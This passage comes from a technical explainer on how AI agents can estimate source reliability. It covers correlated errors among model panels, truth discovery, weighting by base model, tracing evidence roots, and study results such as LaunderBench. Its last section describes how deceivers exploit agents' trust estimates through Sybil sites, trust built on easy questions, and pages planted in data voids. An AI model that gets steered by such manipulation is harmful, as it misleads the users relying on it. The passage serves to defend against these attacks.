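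Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard statistical formula to convert correlation into a number of independent votes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

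The nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right about 91% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have given the same wrong answer. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items people disagreed on, so some of the errors may be matters of judgment. But the nine models were worth only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, comparing pairs of responses.

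Two statistical corrections, the Dawid–Skene model and voting weighted by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p1 and p2, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

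P(both accept) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 15% of false claims would reduce it to 6.8%.

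In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With a second type of classifier, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An agent choosing a model for a second opinion should therefore give more weight to the model's accuracy than to which company made it.

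Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The agent asks both models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, because one of the statements is false. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds only 6 of the 10 shared errors, so it gives a minimum count, and it is least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves.

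High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error. In a small exploratory test with 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

Voting also can't select an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. That is more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Usually, though, when a vote is wrong, at least one model had the right answer. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

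### Giving each group of agents one vote

Berti-Equille tested whether truth discovery could correct for groups of agents that share a base model. The 13 agents differed in their prompts and setup but ran on only five small open models. Six used Llama 3.2, four used Qwen 2.5, and the other three used Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. They answered 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The Llama agents were the largest group and also the least accurate. They were right 43% to 49% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% for the Qwen agents.

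The method is a one-coin Dawid–Skene model with an extra weight that shrinks the votes of agents in a group. An agent can set the weights without any correct answers in two ways:

- **By base model.** Each agent's weight is 1 divided by the number of agents on the same base model. Each Llama agent gets a sixth of a vote, so the six together have one.
- **By raw agreement.** Each agent's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of other agents that agree with it closely). Agreement here is the share of questions on which two agents give the same answer minus the share on which they differ. With a threshold of 0.5, this found exactly the same groups as the base models did.

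Berti-Equille later repeated the test with 10,000 questions. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

| Method | 160 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 67.4% |
| Weights by base model | 71.6% | 70.7% |
| Weights by raw agreement | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| The same method without weights | 51.3% | 63.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | not reported |
| DEPEN, an older method that looks for copying | 57.0% | not reported |
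| Best single agent, chosen with correct answers | 82.3% | 78.7% |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain vote because it treated agreement among the Llama agents as evidence of reliability. Its answers matched the most common answer among those six agents on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. Its ranking of the agents correlated at −0.62 with their true accuracy, compared with +0.94 for the method with agreement weights. The model does work when errors are independent, beating voting by 99.2% to 97.8% on simulated agents.

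Nearly all the improvement came from the weights. A single weighted vote, without reliability estimates, scored 71.7%. An agent that knows which models its sub-agents run on could calculate that vote in one step, and would need the loop only to find out which sub-agents are reliable.

The weights also worked better than giving each group one vote, decided by its internal majority. With the same groups, that method scored lower, at 67.2%, because it discards any disagreement within a group.

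On three other sets of questions, the label-free versions made no significant difference. Almost every agent was right about the school science questions in SciQ. On ARC, which has harder science questions, weighting by base model scored 87.9% and voting scored 84.7%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, weighting by base model scored 58.6% and voting scored 65.0%.

Berti-Equille also tried setting the weights by shared errors, as in the test by Dong and colleagues. This is circular, because without an answer key a method can identify errors only by comparing each answer with its current best guess. If the dependent group is the majority, its answers become the best guess, so the method counts the group's errors as correct and finds no errors that its members share.

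Berti-Equille added simulated agents to the ARC data and had them all give the same wrong answer to each question. The accuracy of majority voting collapsed once these agents outnumbered the rest. Weighting agents by base model kept accuracy at about 86% however many were added. When the added agents hid their common origin, weighting by raw agreement still achieved about 72%, but weighting by shared errors achieved only about 46%. Weighting by base model or raw agreement was more robust because neither depends on a guess about which answers are true.

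### When the largest group is right

Discounting a group also reduces its influence when it is right. Berti-Equille formed 713 smaller pools of agents for each of the four question sets and compared weighting votes by base model with a plain vote. On MMLU, weighting did better in 98% of the random pools whose largest group was not the most accurate, typically by 10 percentage points. Weighting did worse in 84% of the random pools whose largest group was the most accurate, typically by 3 points.

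In another experiment, Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent. The accuracy of majority voting rose from 61.2% to 80.8%, while that of weighting by base model stayed at 71% to 72%. The copies added no new information and helped only by giving more influence to the most accurate agent, which scored 82.5% alone. A method that used the agents' accuracies could have given it that influence directly and still discounted the copies.

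An agent would therefore like to know whether its largest group is the best one. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that can be computed without knowing the correct answers: how often the group's answer matches the other agents' answer, and how often the weights change the result of the vote. Over all 2,852 pools, neither was much better than a coin toss at predicting whether the weights would help. Some other statistic might do better, but the answers only show which sources agree, not whether those sources are right, as with the two square roots in the previous section.

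### What a few correct answers are worth

A few questions with known answers, which researchers call labels, are enough to choose which agent to rely on. With 20 labelled MMLU questions, relying only on the agent that got the most right gave an accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for weighting answers by base model. On MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, choosing an agent this way beat every method of combining answers that Berti-Equille tested. On MMLU, five labels were enough to beat weighting by base model. On SciQ, the choice of method hardly mattered because nearly all the agents were right.

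Twenty questions give a rough measure of accuracy. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. That is enough to separate a Qwen agent from a Llama agent, and confusing two of the Qwen agents does little harm. If all the sources were close in accuracy, 20 questions would often fail to identify the best one, but the choice would also matter less.

Other uses of the labels were much less effective. A raw agreement threshold chosen with ten labels scored 66.9% on MMLU, below the 71.3% for one chosen without labels. Holding the known answers fixed in the truth discovery model changed its accuracy on the remaining MMLU questions by at most 0.1 points.

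The agents in this study ran on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the accuracy gap between the groups was unusually large. But combining answers also gained little or nothing over the best single model in Kohli's study and the Colombian test. An agent that often consults the same few tools should collect questions whose answers it can confirm, and use them to find its best source for each kind of question.

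### Copying on the web

Web pages rarely carry a label like "Llama 3.2" that shows where their content came from. Many newspapers print the same agency report, and other sites rewrite a press release or summarize another site's article in their own words. Software that looks for copied text searches for long identical passages, so it can miss a thorough paraphrase.

An agent can ask where each page got its information instead of comparing the wording. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model trace each page to its "evidence root" and count roots instead of websites. Phrases such as "according to AP" or "per the company statement" point to the root. A page that only reports what several outlets have said adds no new root. Two reporters who each gathered facts about the same event count separately, because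 their accounts can be checked against each other.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule to agents' memories. Two records count as independent only if each has at least one known root and they share none. An agent following this rule won't treat three summaries of one document as three confirmations. It also won't count two articles as independent if both cite the same press release, even if each contains its own interviews.

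In the insurance case, the flight-tracking site and the web search both gave 18:32. If the search result links to the tracking site, they count as one source, and the agent has one claim for each time instead of a two-to-one majority for 18:32.

Separate roots don't prove independence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that two documents can depend on a common source that neither records, and that two sensors can suffer from the same interference. Publishers may also lie about where their information came from. (A later section covers copies planted to deceive.)

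Text written by language models can link sources in a way that no citation shows. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The study's sample covers 5.1 million pages since 2019, and its estimates are corrected for AI detectors' mistakes. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. It was also lower on government and university sites than on .com sites.

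Much of this text may contain good information, since the figure includes pages that people wrote themselves and used AI only to edit. But two unrelated sites could each publish claims that a model generated from its training data, without checking them. Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between those pages would be weak evidence. A page's agreement with the agent's own memory would also be weak evidence if a similar model wrote the page.

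Asking several models to read the same pages doesn't help detect copied claims or shared errors. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a panel of three models from different companies, chosen to have as little training in common as possible. The models still made the same errors when they read the same retrieved text.

### Whether models notice a common origin

By default, many models treat repetition as confirmation. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models yes/no questions on disputed subjects, followed by up to ten documents that contradicted the model's first answer. The documents were either all different or paraphrases of a single one. All four models changed their answers more often after reading the paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, changed its answer on 76% of questions after reading paraphrases and on 64% after different documents.

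GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the argument clearer than the original web pages did. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more persuasive than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. Repetition had less effect on that model when the prompt already contained a document on each side.

Repetition can also override a preference for better sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or thing. Most models preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice under the same name, all 13 switched to it.

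The models reacted to the repeated text, not to the number of sources. Two users with separate copies of the table shifted the models' preferences by 34 percentage points on average, and one user with two copies shifted them by 30. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points. An agent could therefore reduce the problem by merging identical claims into one entry that lists all their sources. But models may then give too little weight to sources that confirmed a claim independently, so the entry should also state how many independent origins the claim has.

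Telling the models not to let repetition influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Further training, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed up to 79% of the effect in one small model. Schuster and colleagues add that real pages are much harder to deduplicate than identical tables.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested models on chains of citations. In each of 100 fictional scenarios, five web pages made the same claim, but all ultimately relied on one weak source. In one scenario, several pages gave 1204 as the year a town was founded, and their citations led back to an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. A model failed if it presented the claim as an established fact.

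GPT-4o-mini failed in 96% of the scenarios, GPT-4.1 in 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29%. Five models, mostly newer ones, failed in 5% or fewer. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims supported by at least two independent records, so their low failure rates weren't just the result of withholding judgment.

Some of the good results depended on the weak source sounding weak. When the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed the common origin, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in most cases. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 still clearly distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones.

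Models could often recognize the problem but didn't act on it. When asked directly, GPT-4o classified 97 of the 100 weak claims correctly. But when it passed only a written summary to the next step, 76 of the final answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's classification to the summary reduced that to 3. Giving a model the full map of citations was much less effective than telling it the conclusion. The model that failed most often still failed in 22 of 30 scenarios with the map, but in none when it was told the conclusion.

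Jiao and colleagues therefore suggest that one capable model should trace the claims' origins and pass on its conclusion in a fixed field or sentence. When given correct conclusions, four OpenAI models that had often failed presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. This approach depends on the first model being right, and every page in the test showed whom it was citing, which many real pages don't.

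## Applying reliability estimates to free text and few observations

The truth discovery methods described so far start from a table in which each row is a question, each column is a source, and each cell holds a value that a program can compare with others in the same row. The flight and bookshop tables had more than a thousand rows. In a single session, an agent usually has to work with a few pages of prose from sites it may never have consulted before, while a user waits for a reply.

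Estimating reliability is much faster than collecting the data for it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the usual loop over 1,000 sources in under 0.2 seconds. Getting those sources' answers to a set of test questions took most of 15 hours on one graphics processor.

### Why twenty questions are not enough

In the earlier example of the formula for three sources, sources 2 and 3 had a q of 0.24 (twice their agreement rate of 62%, minus 1). An agent that sees only a sample of questions will get a different value by chance, with this standard error:

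standard error of q = √((1 − q²) ÷ number of shared questions)

With 20 shared questions, the standard error is 0.22, almost as large as q. The agent's estimate of q could easily fall anywhere from −0.2 to 0.7. About one time in five, the two sources would agree on ten questions or fewer, which makes the estimate zero or negative, and the formula then gives no usable answer. If they agreed on 11, the formula would give source 1 an accuracy of 112%, even if the other two agreement rates were exactly right. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 380 questions.

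A better formula would help only up to a point. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves a lower limit on the error of any method that estimates reliability from workers' yes/no answers alone.

Even 20 shared questions are more than most sources offer. In a book dataset described in *SmartMTD* (2017), 55 sources listed the same book, but some books had only one source. Data from web pages is even sparser. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) extracted 2.8 billion facts from over two billion web pages, but 74% of the pages supplied fewer than five.

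### Turning text into comparable claims

Before an agent can compare sources, it has to turn their text into a table of claims. It splits each text into claims, matches those that concern the same thing, decides what each source says about each one, and then weighs them. It can make mistakes at every step.

Suppose a page says that a flight "pushed back at 18:15 and was airborne 17 minutes later". This contains two claims, that the flight left the gate at 18:15 and that it took off at 18:32. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests for splitting text into claims. The claims must be true if the text is true, they must cover everything in it that someone could verify, and each must make sense on its own. To pass the last test, the agent has to add the flight number and the date to each claim.

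Adding context to a claim can introduce information that the source never gave. *TriQua* (2026) compares several extraction methods and finds that VeriScore, which produced the most self-contained claims, sometimes added such information. Splitting a statement too little causes a different error. In the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model repeatedly accepted a multi-part statement after finding evidence for only some of its parts.

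Splitting text further into claims has no natural stopping point, since "California banned plastic bags" also implies that California exists. Counting such trivial claims would make almost any source look accurate. When Dong and colleagues at Google hand-checked 100 websites that their method had rated above 90%, they found that 12 had scored that high largely because of trivial claims. One Hindi film site, for example, listed the language of each film as Hindi.

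Matching requires the agent to recognize that "29,029 feet" and "8848 meters" are the same height for Mount Everest, an example from the truth discovery survey by Li and colleagues. Otherwise, it will count two sources that agree against each other. It also has to rule out the apparent conflicts described in the first section, including those between narrower and broader answers. For example, "Honolulu", "Hawaii" and "the USA" are all correct answers to where Barack Obama was born.

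Next, the agent decides whether each source supports a claim, denies it, or is silent. Silence is hard to detect because a language model that finds nothing relevant in a document may answer from memory. Hwang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to answer trivia questions using only the documents provided. When the documents were irrelevant, it output "I don't know" only 51% of the time, the right answer 26% of the time, and an invented answer 23% of the time. An agent that recorded these answers would credit or blame the source for answers that came from the model.

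The researchers added a second model that scores how well an answer matches the documents, and replaced poorly matching answers with "I don't know". This raised the rate of correct "I don't know" responses to 91%, while the rate of right answers drawn from accurate documents fell only from 96% to 94%. A stricter threshold would have lowered the rate of right answers to 85%. The filter was less necessary for GPT-4o-mini, which already responded "I don't know" 88% of the time.

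An agent weighing claims may blame a source for an error that the agent itself made while reading. Dong and colleagues at Google found that extraction errors were far more common in their data than errors on the pages themselves. They illustrate the problem with eight web pages and five programs that read them. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. But the programs make so many mistakes that each nationality appears 12 times in their output.

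Their method estimates separately whether a page actually contains a claim and whether the claim is true. It gives more credibility to programs that mostly agree with one another, so it can discount stray readings. Once the method has recovered the claims on the six pages, the log-odds weights from earlier give "American" a probability of 99.5%, assuming each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible false answers.

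An agent usually has only one reader, its own language model, so it can't compare readings in this way. If it misreads a tenth of a website's claims, a site that is right 95% of the time will look about 86% accurate. The agent should use the lower figure to weigh a claim as it has read it, but not to decide whether to open the site and read it more carefully. The same model is also likely to misread several pages in the same way, which creates dependence between otherwise unrelated sources.

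### Estimating reliability in advance

One way around the shortage of data is to collect a history before any user asks a question. Hwang and colleagues do this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. Their system, RA-RAG, prepares as follows:

1. It generates questions that the documents should answer.
2. For each question, a model answers once per source, using only that source's documents. The filter described above turns unsupported answers into "I don't know".
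3. The system groups answers with the same meaning and runs the usual loop of voting and scoring. A source's weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".

With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 3.5. Log-odds weights, calculated for eight possible false answers, have nearly the same ratio. But the simpler formula underweights near-perfect sources, because increasing accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the weight only from 7.1 to 7.9.

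For each question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable, skips those with nothing relevant, and stops once it has four answers. It then takes a weighted vote. With 1,000 sources, this reduced model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources whether or not they had anything relevant lowered accuracy to 68.9%.

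The researchers tested the system on three public question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with 200 questions from each for estimating reliability and 1,400 for testing. They built the sources themselves, from Wikipedia passages and false documents that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Each source covered about 60% of the questions. In the harder version, some of the nine sources were right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions:

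| Sources that are right only 10% of the time | Ordinary RAG | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Vote using the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 of 9 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as if it had known the true reliabilities, even when most sources were bad. With seven bad sources, it beat the vote by 25 percentage points on TriviaQA and 18 on HotpotQA.

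The design of the test explains much of this success. Each false document supported one of nine wrong answers, chosen at random. A source that was right 10% of the time was therefore effectively picking at random from ten possible answers. Bad sources seldom agreed with one another, so the good ones were easy to identify. If the seven had all repeated one falsehood, they would have won the first vote, as S3, S4 and S5 did in the table of employers.

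Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on two politicians and a social media account that posts news, turning their statements into yes/no questions and checking them against Google News. The first politician's estimated reliability was 17.5%, and fact-checkers' verdicts gave 16.5%. For the second politician the figures were 54% and 61%, and for the account 66% and 74%. Published fact-checks often cover statements by public figures, so the search may have found the verdicts themselves. The politicians' statements came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which selects claims that seem to need checking, so its figures don't show how often either politician is right in general.

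Estimates made in advance go out of date. Hwang and colleagues note that a reliable account can suddenly spread falsehoods if someone hacks it, and RA-RAG's estimate wouldn't reflect this until its next update.

### Judging other agents by their past answers

An agent that works with the same few agents repeatedly can keep its own record of their past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such a record. They first trained small models that saw the other agents' past and current answers together. The models learned to ignore the past answers. Swapping the roles of a reliable and an unreliable agent changed accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points when both agents explained their current reasoning.

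Epistemic Context Learning therefore separates the two. In the first stage, the model receives only the history, which contains past questions and each agent's answers, without labels showing which were correct. It writes a profile of the agents or names the most trustworthy one. In the second stage, it receives what it wrote, the new question and the agents' new answers, but not the history.

In the main tests there were four other agents and a history of five questions. In the harder version, one agent was always right and the other three always argued for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from the exam collection MMLU-Pro, when the agents gave answers without reasoning and the model had to name the most trustworthy one:

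| Model | Without the history | With the history | With the history, after the trusted agent turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B, after further training | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The last column shows that the models relied on the record, and how much accuracy they lose when it misleads them. For Gemini 3 Flash, using the history helps overall as long as the trusted agent is wrong on fewer than about 43% of questions. On GPQA, which has harder science questions, the limit is about 16%, because the model's accuracy fell to 35% when the trusted agent was wrong. The model was less able to check the answers to these questions, so it depended more on whom it trusted.

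Five questions were enough here, although the earlier calculation suggests that even 20 are too few. One reason is that a large model can often tell which past answers were correct, so it has something close to an answer key. The other is that the agents differed as much as possible in accuracy. If one agent were right 80% of the time and another 60%, the better one would answer more of the five questions correctly only 64% of the time, and fewer 14% of the time.

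The gains were smaller when the differences were more natural. With Gemini 3 Flash as the strong agent and three much weaker models as the other agents, the history changed the larger models' MMLU-Pro accuracy by −2 to +5 points. The sample had 90 questions, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

### Deciding one conflict at a time

Agents that share a memory face the problem in a different form. When one agent saves a value that contradicts a stored one, the system has to decide immediately which to keep. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a program that does this with a fixed formula and no language model. It gives each of the two claims a score:

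score = (recency + evidence + trust) ÷ 3

Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. Evidence is the relevance of the support multiplied by a weight for its type: 1.00 for the user's own input, 0.90 for a database record, 0.85 for tool output, 0.75 for a document, 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion and 0.10 for anything unsigned. Trust is the share of the agent's past claims in that domain that later proved correct. The system uses the higher-scoring value if the gap is at least 0.05. Otherwise it keeps the old value active and stores the new one as a pending alternative.

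The program starts each agent's trust at 0.5. Trust drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so an agent with a trust of 0.9 that falls silent has 0.7 a month later. Apart from this drift, only outcomes confirmed from outside the system change trust, so an agent can't gain it by repeating itself or agreeing with others. A good record in coding doesn't raise an agent's trust in medicine. The program also ignores how confident an agent says it is.

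The equal weights can produce odd results. A day-old database record, saved by an agent with neutral trust, scores (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.63. A bare assertion that arrives now from an agent with a trust of 0.9 scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.73 and replaces it. Replacing the record may be right for a stock price but not for yesterday's departure time, which doesn't change. The formula also scores each claim separately, so a second independent source for the same value doesn't raise its score.

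Jlassi and colleagues compared the program with a rule that keeps the latest value. In the table, an avoidable error is one where the correct value was available but the program selected another.

| Test | Rule | Conflicts decided | Right, of those decided | Avoidable errors, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumors on Twitter | Score | 73.7% | 17.7% | not measurable |
| Rumors on Twitter | Latest value | 100% | 16.0% | not measurable |
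| Questions with web sources | Score | 20.6% | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| Questions with web sources | Latest value | 89.5% | 38.4% | 12.2% |
| Artificial data | Score | 57.7% | 69.2% | 12.7% |
| Artificial data | Latest value | 96.6% | 58.8% | 23.3% |

The program made fewer avoidable errors but left many more conflicts undecided. If undecided conflicts count as failures, it was right on only 40% of the artificial cases, compared with 57% for choosing the latest value. It was right in a larger share of the conflicts it did decide, but that improvement is statistically significant only on the artificial data.

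The tests provide little information about how well trust by domain works with real sources, because the web test fixed both trust and recency at 0.5. On the artificial data, trust alone had an avoidable error rate of 13.3%, close to the full formula's 12.7%, while evidence alone had 24.2%. In the rumor test, the main obstacle was interpreting the text. The researchers used a word list to judge whether a tweet supported a rumor, and no formula could make up for the list's mistakes.

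### A first estimate for an unknown source

A source with no record still needs some weight. An agent can start from the average accuracy of sources of the same type and adjust it as it learns which of this source's claims were correct. The beta distribution makes this easy. It describes the agent's uncertainty about an accuracy with two numbers, a and b, which act like a count of correct and incorrect claims seen in advance. After s claims that proved correct and f that proved wrong:

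estimated accuracy = (a + s) ÷ (a + b + s + f)

Suppose flight-tracking sites are right about 80% of the time on average, and the agent sets a = 8 and b = 2 for a new one. This treats the average as worth ten observations. The agent later confirms that three of the site's times were correct and two were wrong:

| Estimate | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio with five possible false answers |
|---|---|---|
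| Average for the type | 80% | 20 |
| The five confirmed claims alone | 60% | 7.5 |
| Both combined | 11 ÷ 15 = 73% | 13.75 |

After 40 confirmed claims, 24 of them correct, the estimate would be 64%, and the starting figure would hardly matter.

The sum of a and b should reflect how much sources of that type differ. Values of 8 and 2 mean most such sites have accuracies between about 68% and 92%. If the sites differed more, the agent should use smaller numbers with the same ratio, such as 4 and 1, so a site's own record outweighs these starting values sooner. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings* (2017) mentions an earlier method that also starts with a beta distribution for each crowd worker.

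Starting from an estimate for the source's type also keeps one observation from changing the estimate too much. Under the basic formula of Jlassi and colleagues, an agent's trust rises from 50% to 100% after one correct claim. For high-stakes decisions they instead use the lower end of a confidence interval, which is only 21% after one correct claim. The flight-tracking site, starting from the estimate for its type, would go from 80% to 82%.

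The agent should update a source's reliability estimate using only independently confirmed outcomes. If it counted claims as correct because it had accepted them, a high starting estimate would keep rising whether or not the source's claims were true. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent's reusable skills, updating each skill's reliability estimate from externally verified results.

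An agent can also borrow evidence from related sources. Dong and colleagues at Google treat each kind of fact on a page, such as birth dates, as a separate source. If a source has fewer than five facts, they pool it with the same kind of fact from the rest of the website, then with the whole site if necessary. This reduced the average squared error of their probabilities from 0.105 to 0.090. Using known facts to set the initial accuracy, instead of a default, reduced the error more, to 0.054 without pooling, but the researchers scored the results against the same known facts.

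### Ratings and the problem of reputation

An agent could take its starting estimates from published ratings of websites instead. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's search score by a fixed number for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of good results among the top five from 48% to 72%. But the collection labeled its low-credibility sources as such, which the open web seldom does.

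Asking a language model for the ratings seems to add little. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that using a model's own ratings of document trustworthiness raised a score on questions about popular misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19. This fits the weak effect of reliability labels described earlier.

Coverage is a problem even for ratings that a computer calculates from a site's content. Dong and colleagues at Google required five facts to rate a source, and only about 6% of pages and 22% of websites had that many. Popularity ratings cover far more sites but don't measure accuracy. Across 2,000 random websites, the researchers found almost no relation between their accuracy estimates and PageRank, which scores pages by the links to them. Of the 85 sites that passed their hand check, only 20 had a PageRank score above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all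 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy.

Hwang and colleagues object to reputation for this reason, and because it doesn't cover obscure sources. Reputation can also penalize a source for being right before others are. The Google study took its known facts from Freebase, a public database. If Freebase listed a value for an item, the researchers counted any other value as false, so a site that reported a change before Freebase did would have lost credit for it. Estimates based on agreement are also biased against a lone correct source. Li and colleagues cite a task in which 62% of the true answers were each found by only one or two of 18 systems.

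A starting estimate by type is fairer to new sources than treating them as worthless, but it still underrates the good ones. Suppose personal blogs on some subject are right 60% of the time, and the agent starts a new one at a = 6 and b = 4. If the blog is right on 19 of its first 20 confirmed claims, its estimate rises to 83%. On a yes/no question, the blog's claim now multiplies the odds by 5, while a claim from a 95% accurate source should multiply them by 19. The agent accepts this underestimate because most blogs with no record are not that good, and it can't yet tell which ones are.

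A new source's disadvantage becomes permanent if the agent never consults it. RA-RAG stops after four sources have answered, so a source that starts near the bottom of a long list may never get to answer a question and improve its record. An agent can avoid this by occasionally testing a low-ranked source with a question it can check elsewhere, without using the reply in its own answer. It should also start an unrated source at the average for its type rather than at a low rating, because the lack of a rating usually isn't evidence of poor accuracy.

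## Sources that set out to deceive

The formulas so far mostly assume that a source's errors are accidental. But someone who wants an agent to believe something false can choose which question to answer wrongly, which wrong answer to give, and how many websites to publish it on.

Suppose a comparison site names one of six insurers as the cheapest, and its past answers were right 96% of the time. If its errors are accidents that fall evenly on the five wrong answers, it would name this insurer by mistake only 0.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.96 ÷ 0.008 = 120. Now suppose the agent sees a 10% chance that the insurer controls the site and would have it name that insurer whatever the truth:

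likelihood ratio = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.96) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008) = 9

If a second site with the same record agrees, and both sites are independent and honest, the ratio is 120 × 120 = 14,400. With a 10% chance that the insurer controls both, the ratio rises only from 9 to 9.3. In general, if d is the probability that one owner who wants this answer controls all the sites that give it, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ d, however many sites there are. Past accuracy is weak evidence about d, which depends on who owns the sites and what those owners have to gain.

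### Three ways to exploit reliability estimates

One strategy is to run many sites that look unconnected, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. It breaks the assumption that sources err independently and exploits the starting estimate that an agent gives to unknown sources. If blogs of some type are right 60% of the time on average, and a question has five possible false answers, each new blog gets a likelihood ratio of 7.5. Three that agree have a combined ratio of 422, which outweighs the 95 for an established site that is right 95% of the time. The test for copying doesn't help much, because it needs a history of shared mistakes and new sites have none.

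A deceptive source can also earn trust on easy questions and then lie on one that matters, so its past accuracy may not apply to the current question. For example, a new site might start with an estimated accuracy of 80%, using a = 8 and b = 2 in the beta distribution from the previous section. After 40 correct answers to easy questions, the estimate rises to 48 ÷ 50 = 96%. If the site then lies and the agent finds out, the estimate drops only to 48 ÷ 51 = 94%. An agent can reduce this problem by keeping separate records for questions on which the source has something to gain.

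A deceiver can also write a page to match one specific question, so an agent can't assume that the pages it finds are a fair sample of what sources would say. Honest sites rarely deny a claim that nobody has made before, so the planted page may be the only one with an answer. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propaganda exploits such gaps in online information.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) recreates this situation on a simulated web. The researchers wrote 540 false claims and checked that none of their 1,618 background pages mentioned the invented subjects. Agents searched for the exact wording of a claim and saw the top three results. They accepted the claims about as often with keyword search, search by meaning, or a combination of the two, since there was no correction for any of these methods to find.

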